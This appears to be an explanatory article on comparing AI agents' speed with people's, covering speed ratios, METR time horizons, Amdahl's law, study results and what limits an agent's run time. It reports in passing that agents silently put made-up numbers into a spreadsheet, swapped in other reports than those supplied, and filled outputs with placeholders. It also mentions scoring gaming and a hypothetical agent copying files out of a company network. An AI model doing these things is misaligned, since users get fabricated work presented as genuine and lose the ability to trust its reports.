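# Measuring how fast AI agents work compared with people, one at a time and in parallel

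## What "faster than a human" can mean

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task or stops for some other reason. In most agents today, the model is a language model, which reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It writes these tokens one after another.

For example, when a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, the software around the model, called a scaffold, passes the request to the model. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to run the program's tests. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model reads the error messages, writes a change to the code and calls for the tests again. This loop continues until the model reports that the job is complete, sends the user a question or reaches a limit on time or tokens.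 Definitions of an agent vary somewhat. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents.

An agent's run time is the clock time from the start of one attempt at a task to its end. It covers the agent's whole loop, including the time the model spends writing and the time spent waiting for tests to run or web pages to load.

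Agents have a reputation for working many times faster than people. This can mean that one agent finishes a task sooner than a person would, that a group of agents gets through more tasks, or that agents act before anybody can respond. The same agents can be slow in one sense and fast in another.

### Finishing sooner, finishing more, acting first

The speed ratio is one person's time on a task divided by one agent's time on the same task, done to the same standard. If a person needs four hours and an agent needs half an hour, the ratio is 8. An agent that finishes in five minutes but falls short of that standard has no speed ratio on that task, because it has not done the task.

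Throughput is the number of accepted tasks a group finishes per hour. A manager can raise it by adding members, even if no member gets faster.

Suppose one kind of task takes a person 4 hours and an agent 8 hours. The speed ratio is 0.5, so the agent is half as fast. If 100 such agents run at once (a concurrency of 100), each on its own task, they finish 100 tasks in an eight-hour day, while the person finishes 2. The agents' throughput is 12.5 tasks per hour, which is 50 times the person's 0.25.

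Which side is faster for a customer depends on how many tasks are waiting. With one task, the person delivers after 4 hours and the agents after 8, with 99 of the agents idle. With two tasks, both sides finish in 8 hours. With 100 tasks, the agents still need 8 hours, while the person needs 400, or fifty working days. The example also assumes that the tasks are independent and that every result is good enough to accept. With real agents, both assumptions often fail.

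"Faster" can also mean acting before another party can respond. Here the agent's time is compared with how long an organisation needs to notice an event, decide what to do and carry it out, rather than with a human worker's time. Suppose an agent takes 8 hours to copy files out of a company's network, and a human intruder would take 4. If the company needs 24 hours to spot the intrusion and cut off access, the agent finishes with 16 hours to spare, even though it is slower than the human. If a filter blocks the transfer within a second, even an agent 20 times faster than the human would be too late, because it would need 12 minutes.

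A multiple such as "50 times faster" means little unless the writer states what it is a multiple of. The problem is worse in forecasts about many fast copies of one model working in parallel. These forecasts multiply a speed ratio by the number of copies running at once, and a reader who sees only the product cannot work out either number.

### Working time and elapsed time

Human time can also be measured in two ways. Working time is the hours a person spends on the task. Elapsed time runs from start to finish, including evenings, nights and weekends.

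A person who starts a 16-hour task on Monday at 9:00 and works eight hours a day finishes on Tuesday at 17:00, after 16 hours of working time and 32 hours of elapsed time. An agent that needs 2 hours for the same task is 8 times faster by working time and 16 times faster by elapsed time. If the person starts on a Friday instead and takes the weekend off, the elapsed time grows to 80 hours. The agent is then 40 times faster by elapsed time but still 8 times faster by working time.

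The gap between working time and elapsed time depends on the length of the task. There is no gap for a one-hour job done mid-morning, but there is a large one for a month-long project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) equates a month with 167 work hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours. For a project of that length, switching from working to elapsed time therefore multiplies the speed ratio by more than 4 if the agent runs around the clock.

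Working time suits questions about labour and cost, and elapsed time suits questions about when a result will arrive or who acts first. A comparison is misleading if it uses elapsed time for the person but leaves out the agent's waiting time. In the Monday example, the agent finishes at 11:00, after 2 hours. If a colleague has to check the result before anyone can use it, and that colleague is away until Tuesday at 9:00, the agent's elapsed time is 24 hours. The agent is then about 1.3 times as fast as the person, instead of 16 times.

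### The time horizon is a measure of difficulty

The best-known number about agents that comes in hours is not a speed. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had agents attempt the same tasks several times, and scored each attempt as a success or a failure. Then they fitted a curve for each agent:

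p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, and t is the human time for that task, the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The fit gives each agent its own h and β, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon.

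This formula doesn't include the agent's run time. An agent that finishes a set of tasks in minutes gets the same horizon as one that takes all night, as long as they succeed equally often within the limits the testers set.

Many readers nonetheless take a five-hour horizon to mean that the agent works for five hours. In the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page of running results, METR explains that the horizon is "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not the length of time for which agents can act autonomously. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, but it does not report exact run times because these vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's setup. Nobody can work out a speed ratio from a horizon alone. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the metric,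 a lead author of the original study at METR (2026) described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means one step after another, as one person would do the work.

Data on real use show how far the two kinds of hours can differ. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works between starting on a user's request and stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, was about 42 minutes. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period. The two figures describe different tasks, and a stretch of work in Claude Code also ends when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, so dividing five hours by 42 minutes doesn't show that the agent is seven times faster than a person. Anthropic also warns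 that the numbers are not directly comparable.

The same caution applies to current results, such as the evidence from METR's evaluations of public models as of November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). We can't tell from a time horizon, however long, whether the agent runs for one hour or thirty.

Even as a measure of difficulty, the horizon needs careful interpretation. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Individual estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for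 Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

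### One long task or many short ones

A time horizon makes sense only if "a task" has a definition, and METR's definition matters a good deal for parallel work. METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. METR treats a search for particular facts in ten million words of text the same way, since many readers could each take a portion. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

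Without this rule, anyone could inflate a speed ratio by adding agents. Suppose an agent takes 15 minutes to solve a problem that takes a person an hour, which is a ratio of 4. A thousand such agents would solve a thousand such problems in 15 minutes, while one person would need 1,000 hours, which gives a ratio of 4,000. But a thousand people would finish in one hour, so the agents are still only 4 times faster. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from having more workers, which may be worth a great deal if agents are cheap and a thousand mathematicians are expensive or unavailable.

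Extra agents speed up the debugging job far less. How long it takes depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Adding agents can shorten the work outside that chain, but shortening the chain itself requires faster steps or a method that needs fewer of them in sequence. If a project would take one person 1,000 hours, almost all of those hours may be on the critical path or almost none, and you can't tell which from the total.

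### Amdahl's law

Most jobs mix work that agents can speed up with work that they cannot. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented an argument in 1967 about the same problem in computing, where extra processors help with some parts of a program and leave others as they were. Microsoft's *Amdahl’s Law* (2005), a short post for programmers, gives the resulting law as a sum of two times. The part that nobody has improved takes as long as before, and the improved part takes its old time divided by s. Dividing the old total by the new total gives the overall speedup S:

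S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the work that got faster, and s is the factor by which that work got faster.

Suppose a job takes a person 10 hours, 8 writing code and 2 in meetings with the client. If an agent writes the code 8 times as fast, the code takes 1 hour and the whole job takes 3. With f = 0.8 and s = 8, the formula gives S = 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, S would rise only to 5, because the 2 hours of meetings would remain. In general, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s is.

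The formula also covers parallel work, with s as the number of workers who share the part that divides evenly. Hill and Marty's *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* applies the basic law to a computation that is 99% parallel. The computation runs 72 times faster with 256 processors and 91 times faster with 1,024, so quadrupling the processors increases the speed by about a quarter.

For example, when METR evaluates a model, it does about 1,000 agent runs, which in theory should take about a day. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several human reviewers check runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring. If the runs do take one day, agents that finished instantly would make a two-week evaluation only about 8% faster.

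Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest unchanged, but this assumption can fail with agents. METR warned in a January 2026 note that an AI which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour. The human share of the job then grows as the agent's share shrinks, and the true speedup is smaller than the formula gives.

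These dependencies set the order in which to measure. The first step is to time one agent against one person on the same task, since every larger figure builds on that ratio. The second is to record where the agent's time goes, which shows whether the ratio would hold on other hardware or other work. The third is to find how many agents the hardware and money allow, and how far they can share a single job. Failed attempts and human checking reduce the result, so a calculation that omits them will overstate what an organisation can expect. Only the corrected figure is suitable to compare with the records of organisations that use agents, or with the time that institutions take to respond.

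## Timing one agent against one person

A speed ratio compares how long a person and an agent take on the same task. Both times depend on choices the evaluator makes beforehand: which task to use, which person to time, what each is given at the start, which minutes to count, and how to treat failed attempts. Published ratios range from a few to several hundred, and much of that spread comes from these choices.

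Two studies report times for both agents and people. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared agents with freelancers on 16 office tasks. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, compared agents with engineers on eight building-engineering projects, such as forecasting a building's occupancy for the next day. Based on these times, agents were about 8.5 times as fast as people in the first study and from about 50 to 1,000 times as fast in *Buildrix*.

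### Tasks, people and context

The choice of tasks matters because agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. METR uses self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. These are easy to time, but they leave out the earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that most real work draws on. To cover a broad range of work, Wang and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and picked out 2,131 tasks that people in 287 occupations do on computers. They grouped the skills involved into data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and chose or wrote 16 tasks to represent them. Jiang and colleagues collected projects that practitioners had already finished. These projects are realistic, but the human success rate is 100% because the set excludes any that people failed to finish.

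Evaluators call the people they time baseliners. METR hires skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It conceded in a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons are measured in human time, so a speed ratio would move by a similar factor. An agent that looks 8 times faster than one group of professionals might be 3.5 times faster than a quicker group, or 18 times faster than a slower one.

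Baseliners also tend to start a task without knowing the project. METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and it expects its human times to be too long for an expert who already knows the project. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers an estimate that people without context take 5 to 18 times as long. One argument there is that the gap is this large only when someone with context can apply months of accumulated knowledge to a task of ten minutes or an hour. On a month-long task, a newcomer has time to learn, so already having the context might make someone only 2 to 4 times faster, or hardly faster at all.

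The agent usually lacks context too, so a test against low-context people is fair, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when an agent takes over from an insider. If an agent is 10 times faster than newcomers on hour-long tasks, and newcomers are 5 times slower than insiders, the agent is only twice as fast as an insider. If newcomers were 18 times slower than insiders, the agent would be slower than an insider.

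Motivation also affects the human time. METR asks its baseliners to work as quickly as possible, and Kwa and colleagues paid them extra for speed or success. An engineer on an ordinary project gets no such bonus and may take longer to do the same work.

### Instructions, tools and the clock

METR generally gives baliseners the same instructions and tools as agents. This is harder when the human work is already done. In *Buildrix*, the engineers had finished their projects before anyone wrote the agents' instructions. Each contributor first described the task as if assigning it to a colleague, then answered a language model's questions until the goal, input files, required outputs and grading rules were all clear. Agents succeeded in 5% of runs with the initial descriptions and in 76% of the matching runs with the clarified versions. The engineers' reported hours may therefore include time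 spent working out requirements that the agents got in writing.

People timed for a human baseline in 2025 or later may also be using AI. Wang and colleagues let their freelancers use any software they liked, and 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for a single step of the job worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its output. An evaluator who wants to compare an agent with an unaided person therefore has to forbid AI tools, or at least record who used them.

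For the clock, a natural rule is to start when a worker receives the instructions and stop when the worker submits the result. For an agent, that interval is the run time, waiting included. Some published figures count only the time the model spends generating text, which makes the agent look faster. Others count the whole run but ignore the human work around it. The two ratios below show how much this can matter:

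run-time ratio = H / R

whole-job ratio = H / (P + R + C)

Here H is the person's time, R is the agent's run time, P is the time somebody spends preparing the instructions, and C is the time spent checking the result. If a person needs 8 hours and an agent 10 minutes, the run-time ratio is 48. With 50 minutes of preparation and an hour of checking, the whole-job ratio is 4. A human worker also needs instructions and sometimes a reviewer, so a fair comparison adds those times to H. Preparation and checking matter more for the agent because its run is so short.

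Time limits can also distort the agent's measured time. METR limits the tokens and time its agents can use. If an evaluator stops every run after an hour, the average time for successful runs will leave out attempts that would have succeeded later. Evaluators should publish the limit with the run time.

### Grading and failed attempts

The agent and the person need to meet the same standard. Wang and colleagues graded with programs that check a result at several points. Jiang and colleagues used a score from 0 to 100 with a pass mark on each required measure. Automatic grading is consistent, but it gives no credit for work beyond the standard. In the freelancer study, two thirds of the people who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made only a laptop version. The people also put more effort into layout and formatting. The extra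 time makes them look slower in the speed ratio, even though a client might gladly have paid for the result.

Failed attempts need separate treatment because an agent that gives up quickly can look fast. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person four hours. An agent completes five of them in 30 minutes each and abandons the other five after 2 minutes each. Its average run is 16 minutes, which makes it look 15 times as fast as the person, but on the tasks it completed it was 8 times as fast. An agent that keeps trying until it hits a time limit looks slower than it is. The remedy is to compare only tasks that both the agent and the person completed, and to publish their success rates alongside.

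That remedy has a drawback, because the completed tasks are the ones that suit agents rather than a random sample. If the ratio is 8 on the half of the work that an agent can do, a manager can't infer anything from it about the other half.

Discarding failed human attempts biases the comparison the other way. When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it leaves out those who failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But some of them probably gave up because the task was taking too long. Suppose two people finish in 2 and 3 hours and a third quits after 6. The geometric mean of the two successes is about 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 6 hours, the mean of all three is at least 3.3 hours, and every speed ratio based on it rises by at least a third. Survival analysis, a statistical method from medical research, treats unfinished attempts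 as lower limits in this way. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised METR's horizons by 28 to 47%.

Evaluators often estimate how long people would take on long tasks instead of measuring it, because qualified people are expensive to hire for days at a time. METR says most of the longer tasks in its original set had no human baseline. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The evidence for ratios is therefore weaker for multi-day tasks than for tasks that take an afternoon.

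The type of average also matters. METR's geometric mean gives less weight to very slow people, and METR says the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. The choice can matter much more when averaging across tasks. If a person needs 1 hour for one task and 10 hours for another, and an agent needs 1 minute and 5 hours, the agent is 60 times faster on the first and 2 times faster on the second. The ordinary mean of these ratios is 31 and the geometric mean is about 11. But a person would need 11 hours to do both tasks and the agent about 5, so the agent is only 2.2 times faster for the whole workload. This last ratio, the person's total time divided by the agent's, is the one to use for estimating when a batch of work will be done.

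### Freelancers against agents on 16 tasks

Wang and colleagues hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, through the marketplace Upwork. A recording tool logged their mouse and keyboard actions and took screenshots. Four agent setups also attempted every task, for a total of 64 runs. The setups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4.

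Over all attempts, the agents took 88.6% less time than the people. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, or 11.7% of the human time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. Removing the failures hardly changed the result, so the agents' speed advantage was not due to some of them quitting early.

The study's introduction also makes the larger claim that agents work "88.3–96.6% faster". The upper figure is the reduction in the number of actions over all attempts, not in time. The same reduction in time would make agents about 29 times as fast. On tasks that both completed, agents took 96.4% fewer actions than people, or about one for every 28 human actions.

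The action counts help explain the agents' speed. The average human recording had 981 actions and the average agent run about 34, but a person's action might be typing a short phrase, while an agent's might be writing an entire file. If agents take a twenty-eighth of the actions but need about an eighth of the time, each of their actions takes roughly three times as long as a human one. The agents worked in fewer, larger steps rather than by clicking and typing quickly, and they nearly always wrote programs to do the work, even for slides and logos.

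The quality of the agents' work was much lower, with success rates 32.5 to 49.5% below the freelancers', and some failures were hard to notice. One agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, a simple job for a person, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found online instead. A client who measured only delivery time would have counted both as fast work.

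The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The ratio may have changed too, although it's not obvious in which direction. Better models can finish harder tasks, which may need longer runs.

A smaller experiment in the same study timed an agent that had some human help. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it could not find the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and completed the analysis in 68.7% less time than a person working alone, or about three times as fast.

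### Engineers against agents on eight projects

Jiang and colleagues tested six much newer models, three from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They ran each at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning text the model generates before acting. The agents worked without human help in isolated workspaces. The researchers graded 143 runs with the clarified instructions.

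The average run took about 9 minutes, and the median was 4. The engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per project, or about 50 to 1,000 times as long as the average run. These limits are rough because they compare the average run across all projects with the shortest and longest human times. Using the median run instead would more than double both limits.

The agents' average quality score was 78 out of 100, close to the engineers' 84. They matched or beat the engineer on three of the eight projects, and 79% of their runs passed.

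Several choices in the design nonetheless raise the ratio. The human hours are self-reported, and each project has only one engineer. The agents' average also includes the 30 failed runs, some of which were short partly because they skipped the slow part of the job. On a weather-data task, some agents had no internet access, and nine runs filled the output files with placeholder values in the right format. On another task, agents that had not found the building simulator EnergyPlus used simplified substitutes instead of the required simulations.

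Preparing the instructions took longer than running the agents. Contributors spent a median of 65 minutes (range 18 to 133) answering questions to complete a task description. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is little compared with 8 to 160 hours of engineering, but it is about seven times the average agent run. Adding 65 minutes to the agent's 9 lowers the ratios from 50–1,000 to about 6.5–130, not counting the time needed to check the result.

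The preparation may be worth much more if a firm can reuse it. If an engineering office needs the same analysis for 100 buildings and one description serves them all, the 65 minutes come to 39 seconds per building, and the ratio for an eight-hour analysis returns to near 50. The ratio of 6.5 is a better fit for a job that comes up only once.

### "Several times" and "100 times"

METR gives no exact figure for "several times faster", but it attributes the speed to agents taking fewer actions, having less to look up, and often writing a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually. Many agents also write code faster than people. The point about fewer actions fits the freelancer study, in which fewer steps accounted for the whole advantage.

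In *Buildrix*, average run times on the same eight projects ranged from 2.5 minutes for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.4 minutes for Claude Opus 5.5, a factor of about seven. Luna was also the least successful model, passing 62% of its runs compared with 78% for Opus. A single average for all agents would hide these differences in speed and success. Model size, hardware, tools and the amount of reasoning all affect run time.

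In 2025, OpenAI said that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval collection about 100 times faster than human experts, and about 100 times more cheaply. By Jiang and colleagues' count, GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comes with a human expert's work and the time it took. The speed figure counts only the time the models spent producing their answers. As OpenAI acknowledged, this leaves out human oversight, repeated attempts and the work of fitting the result into a real workplace.

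At 100 times human speed, a model would finish an eight-hour task in just under 5 minutes. If a colleague spends 30 minutes on the request and another 30 minutes reviewing the answer, the job takes about 65 minutes, which is only 7.4 times as fast as a human. GDPval measures quality separately, by asking experts to compare the model's work with a human expert's. The figure of 100 is a fair estimate of how quickly a model produces a draft, but it overstates how quickly an office gets a usable document.

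### Equal results or equal time

An evaluator can also give the agent and the person the same number of hours and compare their scores, rather than timing how long each takes to reach a given result. This works well for tasks with no natural finish, such as making a program as fast as possible, but it does not directly produce a speed ratio.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is the standard example. It has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, and 61 experts worked on them for eight hours each. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, every agent outperformed the human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts did better than the best agents, and the experts' results kept improving as their total time increased.

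No single ratio can compare an agent's speed with a person's when the ratio depends on the target score. For example, an agent might reach a score of 40 after two hours and stop improving at 50, while a person reaches 40 after four hours and 80 after eight. The agent is twice as fast at reaching 40, but there is no ratio for 80 because the agent never reaches it.

Agents in RE-Bench also submitted new solutions more than 10 times faster than the experts did. This figure measures only how often they made attempts, and most of their solutions scored close to zero, meaning that they did not improve on the solution everyone started with. Frequent attempts can still be useful when a program scores each one automatically, and the agents occasionally found very successful approaches.

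An evaluator can convert equal-time results into a speed ratio by recording scores throughout the session instead of only at the end. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that did this for people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, so people worked about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model. The pilot compared two AI assistants, but an evaluator could use the same method to compare an agent with a person. The clock counted only active human time, so the ratio excludes any hours in which the AI ran while the participant did something else.

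RE-Bench's scores are for models from 2024. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. The updated time-horizon plot still scores a task's difficulty by how long people take, so it gives no run times for agents. The update also added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks, and for these even the human time in a speed ratio would be uncertain.

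The same article describes two tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can produce a test design in minutes, but if nobody can use the design, the agent's speed can't be meaningfully compared with a person's.

### Why the ratios differ so much

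| Source | Person's time | Agent's time | Failed work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded | Whole run | Left out | About 8.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reported by engineers | Whole run | Included | About 50 to 1,000 |
| METR | Mostly timed contractors | Not published | Left out | "Several times" |
| OpenAI's GDPval | Experts' time | Model's answer only | Scored separately | About 100 |

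The two lowest figures come from comparisons that exclude failed work and mostly use measured human times. The higher figures come from comparisons that use reported human hours or time only part of the agent's work.

The measured speedup on a single task can vary widely depending on whose time represents the person and which parts of the work count toward the agent's time. Suppose an insider can do a task in 3 hours, a newcomer needs 8, and a third person remembers a similar job taking 10. The agent spends 6 minutes generating text in a run that lasts 20 minutes, and somebody spent 40 minutes writing its instructions. Comparing the remembered 10 hours with the 6 minutes of generation gives a ratio of 100. Comparing the newcomer's 8 hours with the whole run gives 24, and comparing the insider's 3 hours with the whole run gives 9. Adding the 40 minutes of writing instructions to the agent's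 time reduces the insider ratio to 3.

But some of the difference between studies is real. An agent's speed advantage is far larger when it can do a job by writing one program than when it must look at images or click through menus. A person cleaning data by hand takes much longer for 10,000 rows than for 100, but writing a program to do it takes almost the same effort for either. On such work, an agent could plausibly be 100 times as fast as a person, even with strict timing. The *Buildrix* projects, which include fitting models to data and computing control schedules, may be closer to this kind of work than the freelancers' slides and logos. To find out how much of the gap is real, a study would need to record agents and people who know the work doing the same projects, and count preparation time.

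## What sets an agent's speed

*Buildrix* and the freelancer study each give an agent's run time as a single number. The agent spends part of that time waiting for tools, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether a faster model would shorten the run.

### Adding up the turns

A turn is one pass through the agent's loop: the model writes, then a tool carries out its command. The run time is the sum of three parts over all turns:

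run time = Σ (w + n/v + d)

Here w is the wait for the first token, n is the number of tokens the model writes in that turn, v is the output speed in tokens per second, and d is the time the tool takes. n includes reasoning tokens, even if the user never sees them. If an agent starts several tools at once, d is the time of the slowest one rather than the total. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses the same three parts to predict how long each agent in a group will take.

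Suppose an agent takes 100 turns. In each turn it waits 2 seconds for the first token, writes 400 tokens at 60 tokens per second, and spends 1 second on a tool call. The writing takes 6.7 seconds, so a turn lasts 9.7 seconds and the run about 16 minutes. If the output speed rises tenfold, the writing takes 0.7 seconds and the run about 6 minutes. The run is only 2.6 times as fast because the other 3 seconds of each turn don't change. Even with instant writing, the run would take 5 minutes, a limit that follows from applying Amdahl's law to a single agent.

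*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides real logs to compare with the example. They come from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their own work over about eight months. For Codex, the median output speed was 61.3 tokens per second and the estimated wait for the first token was 3.1 seconds. The median turn had only 214 output tokens, but some turns were much longer. Dividing the total output by the number of turns gives a mean of about 520, which is the figure to use when adding up the turns in a run.

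The tool time in the example is much too low for these developers. An average request took 4.3 minutes and 8.8 turns, or about 29 seconds per turn. At Codex's speed, waiting for the first token and writing 520 tokens would take about 12 of those seconds, and most of the other 17 presumably went to tools. A tenfold increase in output speed would cut the average turn to about 22 seconds, making it only 1.4 times as fast. This estimate is rough because it applies Codex's speed to both agents.

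A few very long tool calls explain the difference. In the same logs, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a hardware test by the company Artificial Analysis, gives a median of about 1 second for tool calls in coding work, as in the example. But delays in that test never exceed 5 seconds, so it leaves out the calls that took most of the developers' tool time. An agent that reads a hundred files and then starts a 20-minute test suite has to wait 20 minutes for the tests, even though its median tool time is well under a second.

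The wait for the first token also varies. The model has to process its input before it writes anything. In a long session, that input includes the earlier conversation, the files the model has opened and the results of its commands. The median turn in the logs had about 119,000 tokens of earlier text and 875 new ones. Servers avoid processing the old text again by caching the intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues found that the cache covered 95.7% of input tokens. Most misses came after the user had paused to read, think or type, because the server had deleted the stored results by then. An agent therefore tends to start more slowly after a break than in the middle of its work.

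### How much of a run the model takes

Studies differ widely on how much of an agent's run time goes to the model and how much to everything else. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model took 71 to 98% of run time across its benchmarks, mostly to write output rather than process input. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16% of the time on tasks with business databases, 19% on general web questions and 37% on BrowseComp, where agents open many pages to find obscure facts. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), running commands on the local machine took an average of 39% of the time on three coding benchmarks.

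*AgentCgroup* (2026) also covers coding but includes the time to start the agent and the isolated environment it works in. Start-up took 31 to 48% of the total time, tools 13 to 24%, and the model only 40 to 45%.

The last column of the table shows how much faster a run would be if the model's share of the time fell to zero.

| Source | Work | Share outside the model | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
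| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Several benchmarks | 2–29% | 3.4 to 50 times |
| *SPORK* | Databases and web research | 16–37% | 2.7 to 6.3 times |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding | 39% | 2.6 times |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding, start-up included | 55–60% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |

Some of this disagreement comes from whether the studies count start-up time. Without it, tools took an average of 20% of the time in *AgentCgroup* with one model and 35% with another, which is close to the other coding result. An agent also starts up only once, so start-up takes up a much smaller share of a run that lasts several hours than of one that lasts a few minutes. But the tasks differ too. Within *AgentCgroup*, tools took between 0 and 86% of the time after start-up, depending on the task.

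An agent's speed also depends on the equipment it runs on. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten kinds of agent, including coding agents, web-browsing agents and research assistants. In five of the ten, tools and their environments took the largest share of the time or about as much as the model. The paper notes that the same agent can seem limited by its model when the model is slow and by its tools when the machine running them is slow. A percentage from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to another company's agents. A company can calculate its own figure from its logs if they record when each model call and tool call starts and ends.

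Faster models make slow tools more important. In the worked example, the wait and the tool call take 31% of the run at 60 tokens per second and 82% at 600. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told an Nvidia conference in 2026 that human developers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but that such delays will hold up agents that work much faster than people. Dean also expects business applications to need a redesign so that agents can work with spreadsheets and documents through programs.

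Some tool time is easy to save. Running tests took 73% of the time that one model in *AgentCgroup* spent on shell commands, so a team with a slow test suite could speed up its agents by making the tests faster. Chang and colleagues found that users of a commercial search agent often triggered the same queries, and that storing the results for reuse cut total search time by 19%.

### Why output speed has a limit

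A language model can process its input quickly because all the tokens are there from the start. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the ones before it. The model has to run through all its layers to produce one token before it can start the next, so a thousand chips can't write a thousand-word answer by each producing one word at the same time.

For each token, the chips also have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, works out how fast this can go. In the simplest case, with one chip and short inputs, the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

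time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

The first is the time to read the parameters, where N is the number of parameters, p is the size of each in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth, or how many bytes the chip can read per second. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, where b is the batch size, or the number of requests the chip handles together, and C is the number of calculations it can do per second.

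Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the parameters once per token would take 42 milliseconds and limit the model to about 24 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic took no time. In practice the model doesn't fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

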